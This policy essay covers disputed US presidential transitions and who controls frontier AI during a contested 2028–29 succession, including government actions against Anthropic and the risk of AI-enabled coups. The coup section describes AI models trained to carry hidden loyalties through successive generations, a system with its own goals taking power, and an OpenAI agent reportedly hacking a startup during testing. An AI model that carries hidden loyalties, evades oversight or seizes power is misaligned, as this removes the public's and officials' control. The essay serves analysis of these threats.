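A president-elect has no power to give orders but needs to learn what the government is doing. A separate law, the U.S. Congress's *Presidential Transition Act of 1963*, provides for this. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs federal buildings, provides offices and pays staff. Other agencies share their files, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of candidates for senior security posts.

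Before 2022, an incoming administration got most of its post-election help only after the head of the General Services Administration formally recognised an apparent winner. In 2000 the agency waited until Gore conceded, 36 days after the vote. The 9/11 Commission found that the dispute had cut the normal transition in half and had hampered the new administration in recruiting, clearing and confirming senior officials. Many important posts below cabinet level stayed empty until the summer of 2001. The commission noted that earlier administrations had also taken about six months to get their teams in place, so its evidence supports the view that a dispute further delays an already slow process. It did not conclude that a longer transition would have prevented the attacks.

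In 2020 the GSA administrator, Emily Murphy, did not recognise Biden until 23 November, sixteen days after the main news organisations had called the election. That left 58 of the 78 days between the election and the inauguration for the formal transition. According to Roll Call's *Presidential transition process changes head to Biden's desk* (2022), Representative Donald Beyer described the 2022 reform as a response to her refusal.

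GSA's *Our role in presidential transitions* explains that, under the new law, help no longer depends on the administrator naming a winner. If two candidates have not conceded five days after the vote (12 November in 2028), both can receive support. GSA must try to give them equal access to agencies and must report to Congress every week. It may stop supporting one of them early if the other's victory is "substantially certain", but must publish its reasons within 24 hours. It must recognise a single winner once a candidate has a majority in the certified results, the electors' vote or the count in Congress. A state with rival slates of electors does not count towards a majority in the certified results or the electors' vote.

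An uncooperative administration could still badly disrupt the transition. Officials only have to "make efforts" towards equal access, and the administrator, whom the outgoing president appointed, judges when the winner is substantially certain. The incoming side can also cause delays, since its access to agencies depends on signed agreements. In 2024, Trump's team did not sign its main agreement with the White House until 26 November, three weeks after he won.

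Two claimants with equal access might still not be told about an AI advance. The law requires officials to prepare a classified summary for the apparent winner, and both candidates would count as apparent winners for this purpose. The summary covers specific threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force. It would include a private company's discovery that its model can do AI research only if someone in the outgoing government knew about the discovery and classed it as a threat.

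### The exercises of June 2020

Few people have rehearsed a disputed handover. The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes the best-known attempt. Rosa Brooks, a law professor, and Nils Gilman, a historian, founded the project in December 2019 because they feared that Trump might manipulate or ignore the election. Its exercises involved more than 100 people from both parties, including former governors, campaign managers and journalists, and 67 of them played active roles.

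Each game had seven teams of two or three people, representing the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. A team proposed a move and the others argued about whether it would work. Referees then decided the outcome, partly by a roll of the dice.

| Starting point | What the players did | Position on 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear result | The outcome came down to Michigan, where somebody had destroyed ballots; the governor sent a separate set of electors for Biden | Two people claimed to be commander-in-chief |
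| Clear Biden win | Trump alleged fraud, then turned to pardons and his business interests | Biden took office |
| Trump won the electors 286–252 but lost the popular vote | Biden withdrew his concession; his side encouraged western states to threaten secession | No agreed president |
| Narrow Biden win | Republican legislatures backed rival electors, but four Republican senators broke with Trump | Biden took office; the Secret Service escorted Trump out |

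The organisers had chosen starting points that would put institutions under strain, so two deadlocks in four games do not imply a 50 per cent risk. Other parts of the design probably made deadlock more likely too. The games left out legal strategy, although judges settle many election disputes, and too few players represented the states. The organisers wondered whether the format had rewarded partisan moves, and conservative critics complained that well-known opponents of Trump had played his campaign. The players spent so much time fighting over the result that they learned little about the formal transition.

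Events after the election matched the games in some respects. Trump alleged fraud in postal voting and pressed state officials to overturn the result, and the transition started late. Biden's win, by 306 electoral votes to 232, was closest to the second game, but Trump's team in that game gave up much sooner than Trump did in reality. The institutions mostly held up better than the players had expected. No state legislature sent a rival slate of electors. Trump's supporters in several states signed unofficial certificates, but Congress never considered them because no governor had approved the electors. In one game, Attorney General William Barr ordered the seizure of postal ballots. The real Barr said publicly that his department had found no fraud large enough to change the result. The project had warned of street violence and a fight in Congress on 6 January, but none of its game summaries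 describes a crowd storming the Capitol.

In both deadlocks, governors sent electors who conflicted with another set from the same state. Under the 2022 rules, Congress should have only one valid set to count from each state, so the same games would probably be harder to deadlock now, unless a team refused to obey the courts.

### Caretaker governments

In parliamentary systems, the old government stays in office as a *caretaker* until a new one can take over, so there is no deadline like noon on 20 January. A caretaker government accepts limits on what it does. In Britain, Australia and many other countries, these limits are largely conventions. Ministers put off major policies, large contracts and senior appointments, or consult the opposition if a decision cannot wait. An outgoing American president keeps every legal power until the term ends.

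Caretaker governments can still act in an emergency. During the 541 days in 2010 and 2011 when Belgium had no fully empowered government, its caretaker ministers sent fighter jets to Libya with parliament's backing. A similar government could probably respond to a sudden AI threat, but it would be expected to leave the decision on a ten-year contract with an AI laboratory to its successor.

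## Which controls over frontier AI belong to the president, and what happens if two people claim the office

Even an undisputed president cannot personally start or stop a model that runs on a company's computers. The company's engineers can, because they hold the weights file and the passwords, and they decide whether the next training run begins. A presidential order depends on them to carry it out, unless the government sends people to seize the machines.

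Some copies run outside the company's control. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model Claude for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses this version. Anthropic limits its use only by contract and has no technical means of enforcing those limits. In a contested succession, whoever commanded the Pentagon's staff could keep using such a copy even if the company objected. But the newest model, still in testing, would usually be on servers that the company controls.

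### The government's levers

A president has indirect control over that model, much of it through officials who apply particular laws to particular companies. The table lists the main controls.

| Lever | Legal basis | Who acts | Speed | Needs the company's cooperation? | After a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Executive order of June 2026, with no specific statute | NSA director and several departments | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Yes | Continues until a president revokes it |
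| Export-control letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Commerce Department | Hours | Not legally, but only the company can cut off its users | Continues until Commerce withdraws it or a court strikes it down |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Two procurement statutes | Defense secretary | Immediately on notice | No | Continues until the secretary or a court lifts it |
| Defense Production Act | The Act itself, if Congress has renewed it | President, or an agency acting for the president | Probably days | In practice, for any engineering work | Existing orders continue, but the new president can cancel them |
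| Defence contract | Procurement law and the contract | Contracting officers | Months to agree, much less to end | Yes to sign, no to end | Still binds the government, which can end it |

Trump signed the early-access order on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a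 licensing requirement through this order, because it invokes no statute.

This control is poorly suited to the December laboratory's situation. The order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities, but the laboratory has discovered that its model can do AI research. The 30 days also count back from a release, and a company can use a model internally for months without planning one. The laboratory could still volunteer the information, but the order does not require it to.

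The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is potentially much stronger. It lets a president require companies to put government contracts first and, on paper, allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo, describes how agencies used the power to prioritise contracts to speed up the production of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. In theory, officials could order a laboratory to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, but the memo calls such an aggressive use unlikely.

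The Act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 Biden used it to make developers report their safety tests and who held their model weights. This power is probably the clearest legal way to force the December laboratory to tell the government about an unreleased model. But the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so whether the Act is in force in January 2029 will depend on later votes.

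### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon used or threatened to use three of these controls against Anthropic within a week. Anthropic had won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

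On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. The California court later noted that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

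Trump acted before the deadline, posting on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal letters were dated 3 March. The designation was the first of its kind for an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

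Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different statute, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court suspended one designation after 17 days. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and it found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

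The courts applied different laws, so their opposite rulings can both stand. Anthropic needed more than six months to get those rulings, even though it had expert lawyers and nobody disputed who was president. In the meantime, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems.

### Eighteen days in June

The export controls on Mythos show how much faster the executive can act when it targets a single company. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defending computer networks. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release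 several times and met no objection.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he raised this on a call about something else, and that the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration.

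Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of an unspecified national security threat. The formal letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

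Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

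Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler denied the action was based on a phone call. He said it followed an evaluation of the risks, but that a different part of the Commerce Department had done that work.

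The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. The department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies that reasoning to Fable, whose users receive answers but never the weights or the source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible, and more so than the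 supply-chain designation.

No judge had to approve any of this before it took effect. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed, said publicly that it disagreed, and sent technical staff to Washington. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

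On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change that list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew all the controls and announced this on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

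OpenAI complied with a government request without receiving a letter. On 26 June it limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and it released the model more widely only after the administration agreed in July. The request had no obvious legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to its competitor.

A similar letter would have less effect on the California laboratory in December 2028. The June letter restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models but let its American staff keep working with them. Losing its foreign researchers could hurt the laboratory badly, but its American staff could keep the automated research running. The letter would also stay in force under the next president, even if a commerce secretary signed it on 20 January, the last morning of the term.

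### Two orders on one Sunday

If Congress has declared one candidate the winner and the loser takes an oath anyway, the loser's orders have no legal force. The laboratory can settle the legal question easily, though it still faces a frightening political one. The case is harder if Congress has chosen neither a president nor a vice president by noon on Saturday 20 January 2029. The Speaker is sworn in as acting president, but the secretary of state takes the oath too, relying on the old argument that a member of Congress is not an "Officer".

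On Sunday the Speaker orders the laboratory to give the NSA a working copy of its newest model by evening, while the secretary of state orders it to shut the model down and give nobody access.

Whoever is president, each order binds the laboratory only if the law authorizes it. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and 55 days later the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman lacked the authority. The laboratory's lawyers should therefore check which statute each order relies on and which official signed it. If the Speaker's order is only a request under the June 2026 order, the company may decline it. If the secretary of state's order is an export-control letter, someone at the Commerce Department must have issued it.

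The claimants are therefore competing for the loyalty of a few officials. Cabinet secretaries usually resign when a new president takes over, but their appointments do not end automatically at noon, and either claimant may try to dismiss them. If the rightful acting president dismisses a commerce secretary at 10 a.m., a letter the secretary sent at 9 could be valid, but one sent at 11 would not be.

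*Obeying the official in place* is the usual course, and the law gives it some protection. Under the *de facto officer* doctrine, courts generally uphold the acts of someone who occupies an office with an apparent right to it, even if that right later proves defective. This lets the public rely on officials without investigating how each one got the job. Traditionally, only one person can hold an office in this way at a time, which favours whoever is exercising its powers. The Defense Production Act also shields companies from damages and penalties for obeying an order under the Act that later turns out to be invalid. It is unclear whether this covers an order from someone who was never lawfully acting as president.

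The doctrine has limits. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to county commissioners in Tennessee because their office had never lawfully existed, and holders of the county's railway bonds lost their money. That would be less of a problem here because the presidency exists. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Court refused to apply the doctrine against a defendant who had objected in time to how his judges were appointed. A laboratory that wants to challenge an order later should therefore object in writing immediately, even if it obeys.

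The greater danger in obeying is practical, because a court may be unable to fully undo it. If the company gives the NSA a copy of the weights and a judge later rules that the Speaker had no authority, the judge can order the agency to delete the file but may be unable to find out whether anyone made another copy.

*Waiting for a court* avoids that mistake if the judges rule quickly. Anthropic's experience suggests that a temporary ruling takes a few weeks and a final one about six months. In the meantime, an order remains binding unless a judge suspends it, and wilfully breaching export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison. Two courts might also back different claimants until the Supreme Court intervened.

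The courts might even refuse to say who is president. In 1842 Rhode Island had two rival governments, and a militiaman working for the older one broke into the house of Martin Luther, who supported the newer one. Luther sued for trespass. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court ruled for the militiaman. It declined to decide which government had been lawful, because it considered that a matter for Congress and the president. If the presidency were in dispute, Congress would be the obvious body left to decide, but in this example it has already failed to. Judges would probably find it easier to rule on whether the order would be lawful no matter which claimant gave it. For example, they could decide whether remote access counts as an export without deciding who runs the Commerce Department.

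*Freezing the system* means stopping all research and outside access while keeping the weights safe. The company can reverse a freeze within hours, unlike a transfer of the weights. But a freeze is not neutral, because it gives the secretary of state most of what the second order demanded. If the Speaker's order is valid under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Customers could sue for breach of contract, and if the freeze extended to the company's released models, organisations that use them to defend their networks would suffer. A freeze also gives competitors, including any in China, time to catch up.

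*Choosing a side* carries the most serious risk, particularly if the favoured claimant uses the system to win the dispute. A company that backs someone who never controls the relevant departments can hardly claim it relied on an apparent official. If its claimant loses, prosecutors may treat the help as part of an attempt to seize power. Even if its claimant wins, customers, employees and courts could hold the company's actions against it.

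The laboratory's safest course is probably to freeze the newest model, keep existing services running for hospitals and network defenders, and tell both claimants in writing that it will transfer the weights only if a court orders it to. It could also let government testers examine the model on its premises, provided they report to both sides. This would not satisfy the Speaker and might still break a valid order, but it would leave the eventual winner with nearly all the choices that existed on Sunday morning.

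### Who should hold the controls

The argument for strong presidential control rests on speed and secrecy. Officials may know about a planned attack that they cannot describe to a company, and a court hearing could take longer than the attack. David Sacks, a White House adviser, presented the action against Fable as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix a dangerous flaw or withdraw the model. The appeals court in Washington was reluctant to interfere with how the Pentagon gets its AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic accepts part of the argument. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

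The threat remains while the presidency is disputed, and a foreign adversary might well choose that time to act. But the argument depends on one identifiable person answering for the decision. If a power takes effect within five hours, one claimant could use it to switch a system off and the other could switch it back on before a judge had read the court filings. The need for speed would then be a reason to give a short-term emergency power to an official whose authority neither side disputes, if there is one.

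The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects that Trump has gained control over releases without a statute and largely in secret. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August 2026 and did not publish it. The article argues that under such a system, officials could quietly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The think tank wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president. Kessler, by contrast, told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

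Congress has started to consider such powers. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to an incident that week in which an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing.

The case for a statute is stronger when the presidency is in dispute, because secret discretion is most dangerous in the hands of someone fighting to keep or win office. A statute that gave the power to "the president" would still leave the laboratory to work out who that was, but if it named a particular official and required a judge to confirm each order within a few days, the laboratory could check an order without first deciding who won the election. Letting Congress overrule the president would help little while Congress was deadlocked, so lawmakers would have to settle the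 procedure well before the election.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues instead that private control of AI is safer than government control. In favour of this view, companies have competitors, their staff can leave and their customers can sue them, while a government that controls frontier systems also has police and an army. The Pentagon dispute offers some support, since the company insisted on a limit on mass surveillance and the government wanted it removed. But few companies build frontier systems, which limits how much competition restrains them, and they make serious mistakes. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China.

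For a few weeks in January 2029, the company might be the only party whose right to hold the system nobody seriously disputed. That strengthens the case for leaving the weights with the company. It also means a few unelected managers could influence who governs the country, which is a good reason to limit what they may do with the model during that time. The company still needs the state's courts and police to protect its property. If the courts and police are also divided between the claimants, it may be unable to keep either side out of its data centres.

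## How the outcome changes when the AI advance comes before, during or after the vote

The laboratory that received two conflicting orders in January 2029 had made its discovery in December 2028, while the election result was still in dispute. If the discovery had come in September 2028, the outgoing administration and the company could have used the system during the campaign, and if it had come in March 2029, the new president would have inherited it. Who gains from the system depends on who has access to it at the time and who can stop them.

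### How AI could help someone take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes the mechanisms in detail. It considers AI that surpasses the top human experts at hacking, weapons design, political strategy and similar skills. The December laboratory does not have such AI yet, though automated research might soon produce it.

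The first mechanism is *loyalty to one person*. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI systems no longer depends on their consent. In one of the report's examples, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never specifies which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In a disputed succession, a system trained to obey "the president" would also have to determine who that is, and Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems tend to have less information than people about recent events and are easier to fool. A system trained to obey a particular person would keep obeying that person even after they had lost.

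This mechanism could matter during a dispute only if the government had already automated much of its work. Nobody could design, test and deploy an army of robots in 74 days. Office software is easier to install, and a president might use emergency powers to put it into agencies quickly, when Congress and the public have little time to examine it.

*Hidden loyalties* are harder to detect. A chief executive whose AI systems do all the research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and some of these would eventually run military equipment. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with access to the training data found it. Passing a loyalty through several generations of models and then through military purchasing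 would take much longer than a handover. But if the loyal systems were already in place by then, they could act within hours.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. It doesn't require AI to be installed in the army or the government, so it is the mechanism most likely to matter within weeks. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and faster research would make each month's lead more valuable. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If the laboratory reached full automation on election day and progress came evenly at that rate, the 74 days of the handover would contain a little under two years'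 worth.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules before AI can seriously help anyone stage a coup. Under these rules, AI systems would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI or get around a laboratory's security. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies would have to build their systems with AI from several independent developers. Government AI could not serve a political party's interests.

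To enforce these rules, several independent groups would try to make the models break them, and auditors would examine the training data as well as the finished model. Security measures would have to restrict even the chief executive. One of the cheaper proposals is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file after training and store copies in several places, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the model. In a contested succession, both claimants and the courts could hold a copy of the fingerprint.

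The report also recommends that laboratories tell employees, officials, outside auditors and legislators from all major parties what their unreleased models can do. It says laboratories should offer wide access to the models' political strategy capabilities, but at first restrict access to hacking capabilities to people who protect critical systems.

The rule that AI should follow the law is least helpful when people disagree about who holds an office. Davidson and colleagues admit they do not know how a system should behave when different authorities make contradictory legal claims. A narrower rule, that the system helps neither claimant act against the other until Congress or a court has settled the matter, might be easier to apply. But it would also deny help to the rightful president, who may need it more.

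A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not spend years planning it. The second point applies well to a disputed election, since a claimant may at first have wanted only to win the vote.

### An advance before the vote

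If the laboratory makes its discovery in early September 2028 and tells the White House, a few executives and officials can use a system that the opposition has never heard of for the nine weeks until the election. Vice President JD Vance may be the Republican candidate, which would mean that one of the two candidates is already part of the government testing the model.

The executives would have their own preferences. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants one federal law to replace the states' AI rules. Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and more than half of it came from those that want stricter safety rules. A laboratory with a private lead in the autumn of 2028 would therefore probably have allies among the candidates,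 and perhaps opponents too.

A campaign with exclusive access to the new AI could plan its strategy, write separate messages for thousands of small groups of voters and search election law for weaknesses. A government could do something similar with its own announcements. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment does not limit how much the government may say, so the practical limits have been staff and money. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a parent in suburban Ohio reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, with invented local crime figures attached, while a law student next door reads about a partisan witch hunt. Federal laws restrict campaigning by officials, but the administration that benefits would have a large say in enforcing them.

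All this probably wouldn't change many votes in nine weeks. Most people would have chosen a side by then, and Davidson and colleagues leave extremely powerful persuasion out of their main scenarios. In a very close election, though, a campaign would need to persuade only a few thousand people.

One side's access to the system might do more damage after the vote. If a newspaper revealed in mid-November that the winning side had used the system for weeks, the loser could reject the result for a reason that no recount can address, since the ballots may be genuine and correctly counted. An advance before the vote could therefore cause a contested succession even if it didn't change the totals.

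Giving both campaigns the same access, as AI 2027 imagines, would remove much of this grievance. But the challenger would have to learn about the model in September, when the company and the White House both have reasons to keep it secret. Some of those reasons are good, because a model that excels at strategy may also excel at hacking. The company could let both campaigns question a restricted version without sharing the weights.

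### An advance during the dispute

By December voting is over, and the people left to persuade are a few hundred judges, governors, members of Congress and military officers. Better AI could help a claimant's lawyers find a flawed certificate or a forgotten precedent. But the other side would also have good public models, the deadlines are fixed, and judges can read only so many filings before the electors vote on 19 December.

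Hacking is more worrying. Coups can succeed with very small forces when everyone else stays out of it, often because the outcome already seems settled. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten carried out a coup in Ghana. Davidson and colleagues imagine plotters hacking an AI adviser that all the officers rely on, then using it to tell each officer that the rest of the army supports the coup. Officials deciding which claimant to obey on 20 January 2029 would also be watching to see whom the others supported, and false messages could reach them within hours.

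People who carry out orders have reasons for caution that AI systems lack. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) observe in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and that a later president may prosecute those who obey an illegal order. During a contested succession, that later president might take over within days, so officials have good reason to hesitate. AI systems cannot be prosecuted, and they may finish a task before a judge can forbid it, leaving the people harmed to seek compensation afterwards.

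A claimant who relied on AI in this way would take a great risk. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the system, because too few people are left to supervise it. If the system has goals of its own, the claimant has made it easier for the system to take power for itself.

More likely, everyone waits, which has drawbacks too. The laboratory's automated research continues, so by late January the model in dispute may be much more capable than the one in December. With everyone else waiting, managers decide which safeguards it gets. A freeze would stop the research, but nobody could promise the company that the freeze would end on inauguration day.

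Waiting also rules out lasting agreements. If the president wanted to negotiate a mutual slowdown with China in December, Chinese officials would want to know whether the next president would keep to it. The outgoing president could not tell them, and neither claimant could speak for the government. A joint response to the danger that might be possible in an ordinary year would have to wait until an American court settled the election.

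### An advance after the handover

If the discovery comes in March 2029, an undisputed new president has years to use it, and voters' earlier choices matter more than anything lawyers do in December 2028. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (August 2026), the writer Seth Herd argues that because the public dislikes AI, both nominees will call for caution in the general election whether or not they mean it. In Herd's view, voters who want a sincerely cautious president should therefore choose one in the primaries, and they have until the end of 2027 to find candidates or convince existing ones. Axios expects both parties' primaries to be wide open.

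Herd thinks such a president could easily slow AI development and force companies to adopt safety measures, even without Congress. The controls that officials used in 2026 partly support this, although they restricted customers and contracts rather than research. The argument also depends on when decisive AI arrives. Herd places much of the probability in the 2029–33 presidential term, whereas the AI Futures Project's November forecast puts full automation of AI research in 2027. If that forecast is right, Trump will make the first decisions, and the primaries will select candidates to deal with the results.

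Readers' first objection to the post was that few voters choose a candidate because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. But Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible, since an issue can matter to most voters even if almost none of them rank it first. Neither poll shows how many voters care about who controls frontier systems, and someone who votes against a noisy data centre near their house may have no view on that.

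Herd thinks AI probably won't be among the top one or two concerns by the primaries. But he expects opinion to shift suddenly once people lose jobs or suffer from hacking, as it did just before the COVID-19 lockdowns. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further. He predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, though he admits this will sound absurd to most Americans.

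Another objection was that campaigning on AI safety could polarise the issue. A candidate who brings it up will probably use it to attack the other party, whose supporters may then turn against AI safety. Concern about AI is now spread almost evenly across the parties, and Herd cites a June 2026 poll in which respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one. Herd suggests that campaigners concentrate on conservatives to preserve this balance. The primaries may limit the damage, because candidates spend them attacking members of their own party, but the nominees then have several months to turn AI into a partisan issue.

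A more pessimistic reader thought that presidents would not act, because many groups believe their cause is a matter of life and death and successful politicians learn to ignore them. Herd replies that when Anthropic's models seemed dangerous, the government restricted them within days. That shows a president can act quickly on a threat that officials can see, but it gives little reason to expect a well-considered decision.

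The choice of candidates may be the weakest part of the argument. A reader who reviewed the leading contenders found that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed some of the strictest limits on data centres but is dismissive of the technology. Vance has read AI 2027 and takes AI seriously, but opposes much regulation. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse". Any of the candidates could change their minds in two years, and a primary voter would have to guess which ones will.

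Herd's plan also relies on the character of one president, who would have more power than earlier ones. That September, Cash reports, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Rozenshtein says this should worry supporters of any party. Presidents have always had more legal authority than they could use, because nobody can direct nearly three million employees. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, and nothing would happen.

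AI could remove that limit in several ways. It could detect every violation of a law that Congress expected officials to enforce selectively. It could also prolong emergencies, because adversaries with AI pose a constant threat, and the country already has more than forty declared national emergencies. The most novel of Rozenshtein's five mechanisms concerns control of the government itself. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo for agreement with the president's views. The model could even supply an opinion on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits. Rozenshtein believes that all five mechanisms are possible with today's technology or will be within a few years.

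Rozenshtein is less confident about remedies. He suggests that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and that the executive should need Congress's permission before deploying highly capable systems. A president could veto either law. The best time to pass one may be before the primaries have chosen the nominees, while neither party knows whom the law would restrain. The UnPopulist similarly points out that a successor from either party will inherit the powers Trump has already gathered.

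### Mass unrest

Strikes and riots could occur before, during or after the vote. Suppose the result is still contested in January 2029, transport workers are on strike in several cities, and crowds have surrounded government buildings.

Officials would probably first want to know who is organising the protests. McGuire notes that the government can buy Americans' phone locations, financial transactions and browsing histories from commercial brokers without a warrant. There used to be too much of this data to analyse, but AI makes the analysis practical. An agency might ask the laboratory for a system that finds strike leaders, or use a model it already has. Rozenshtein's point about enforcement would apply too. Police usually arrest a few of the people blocking a road at a large protest, but an automated system could identify and charge all of them.

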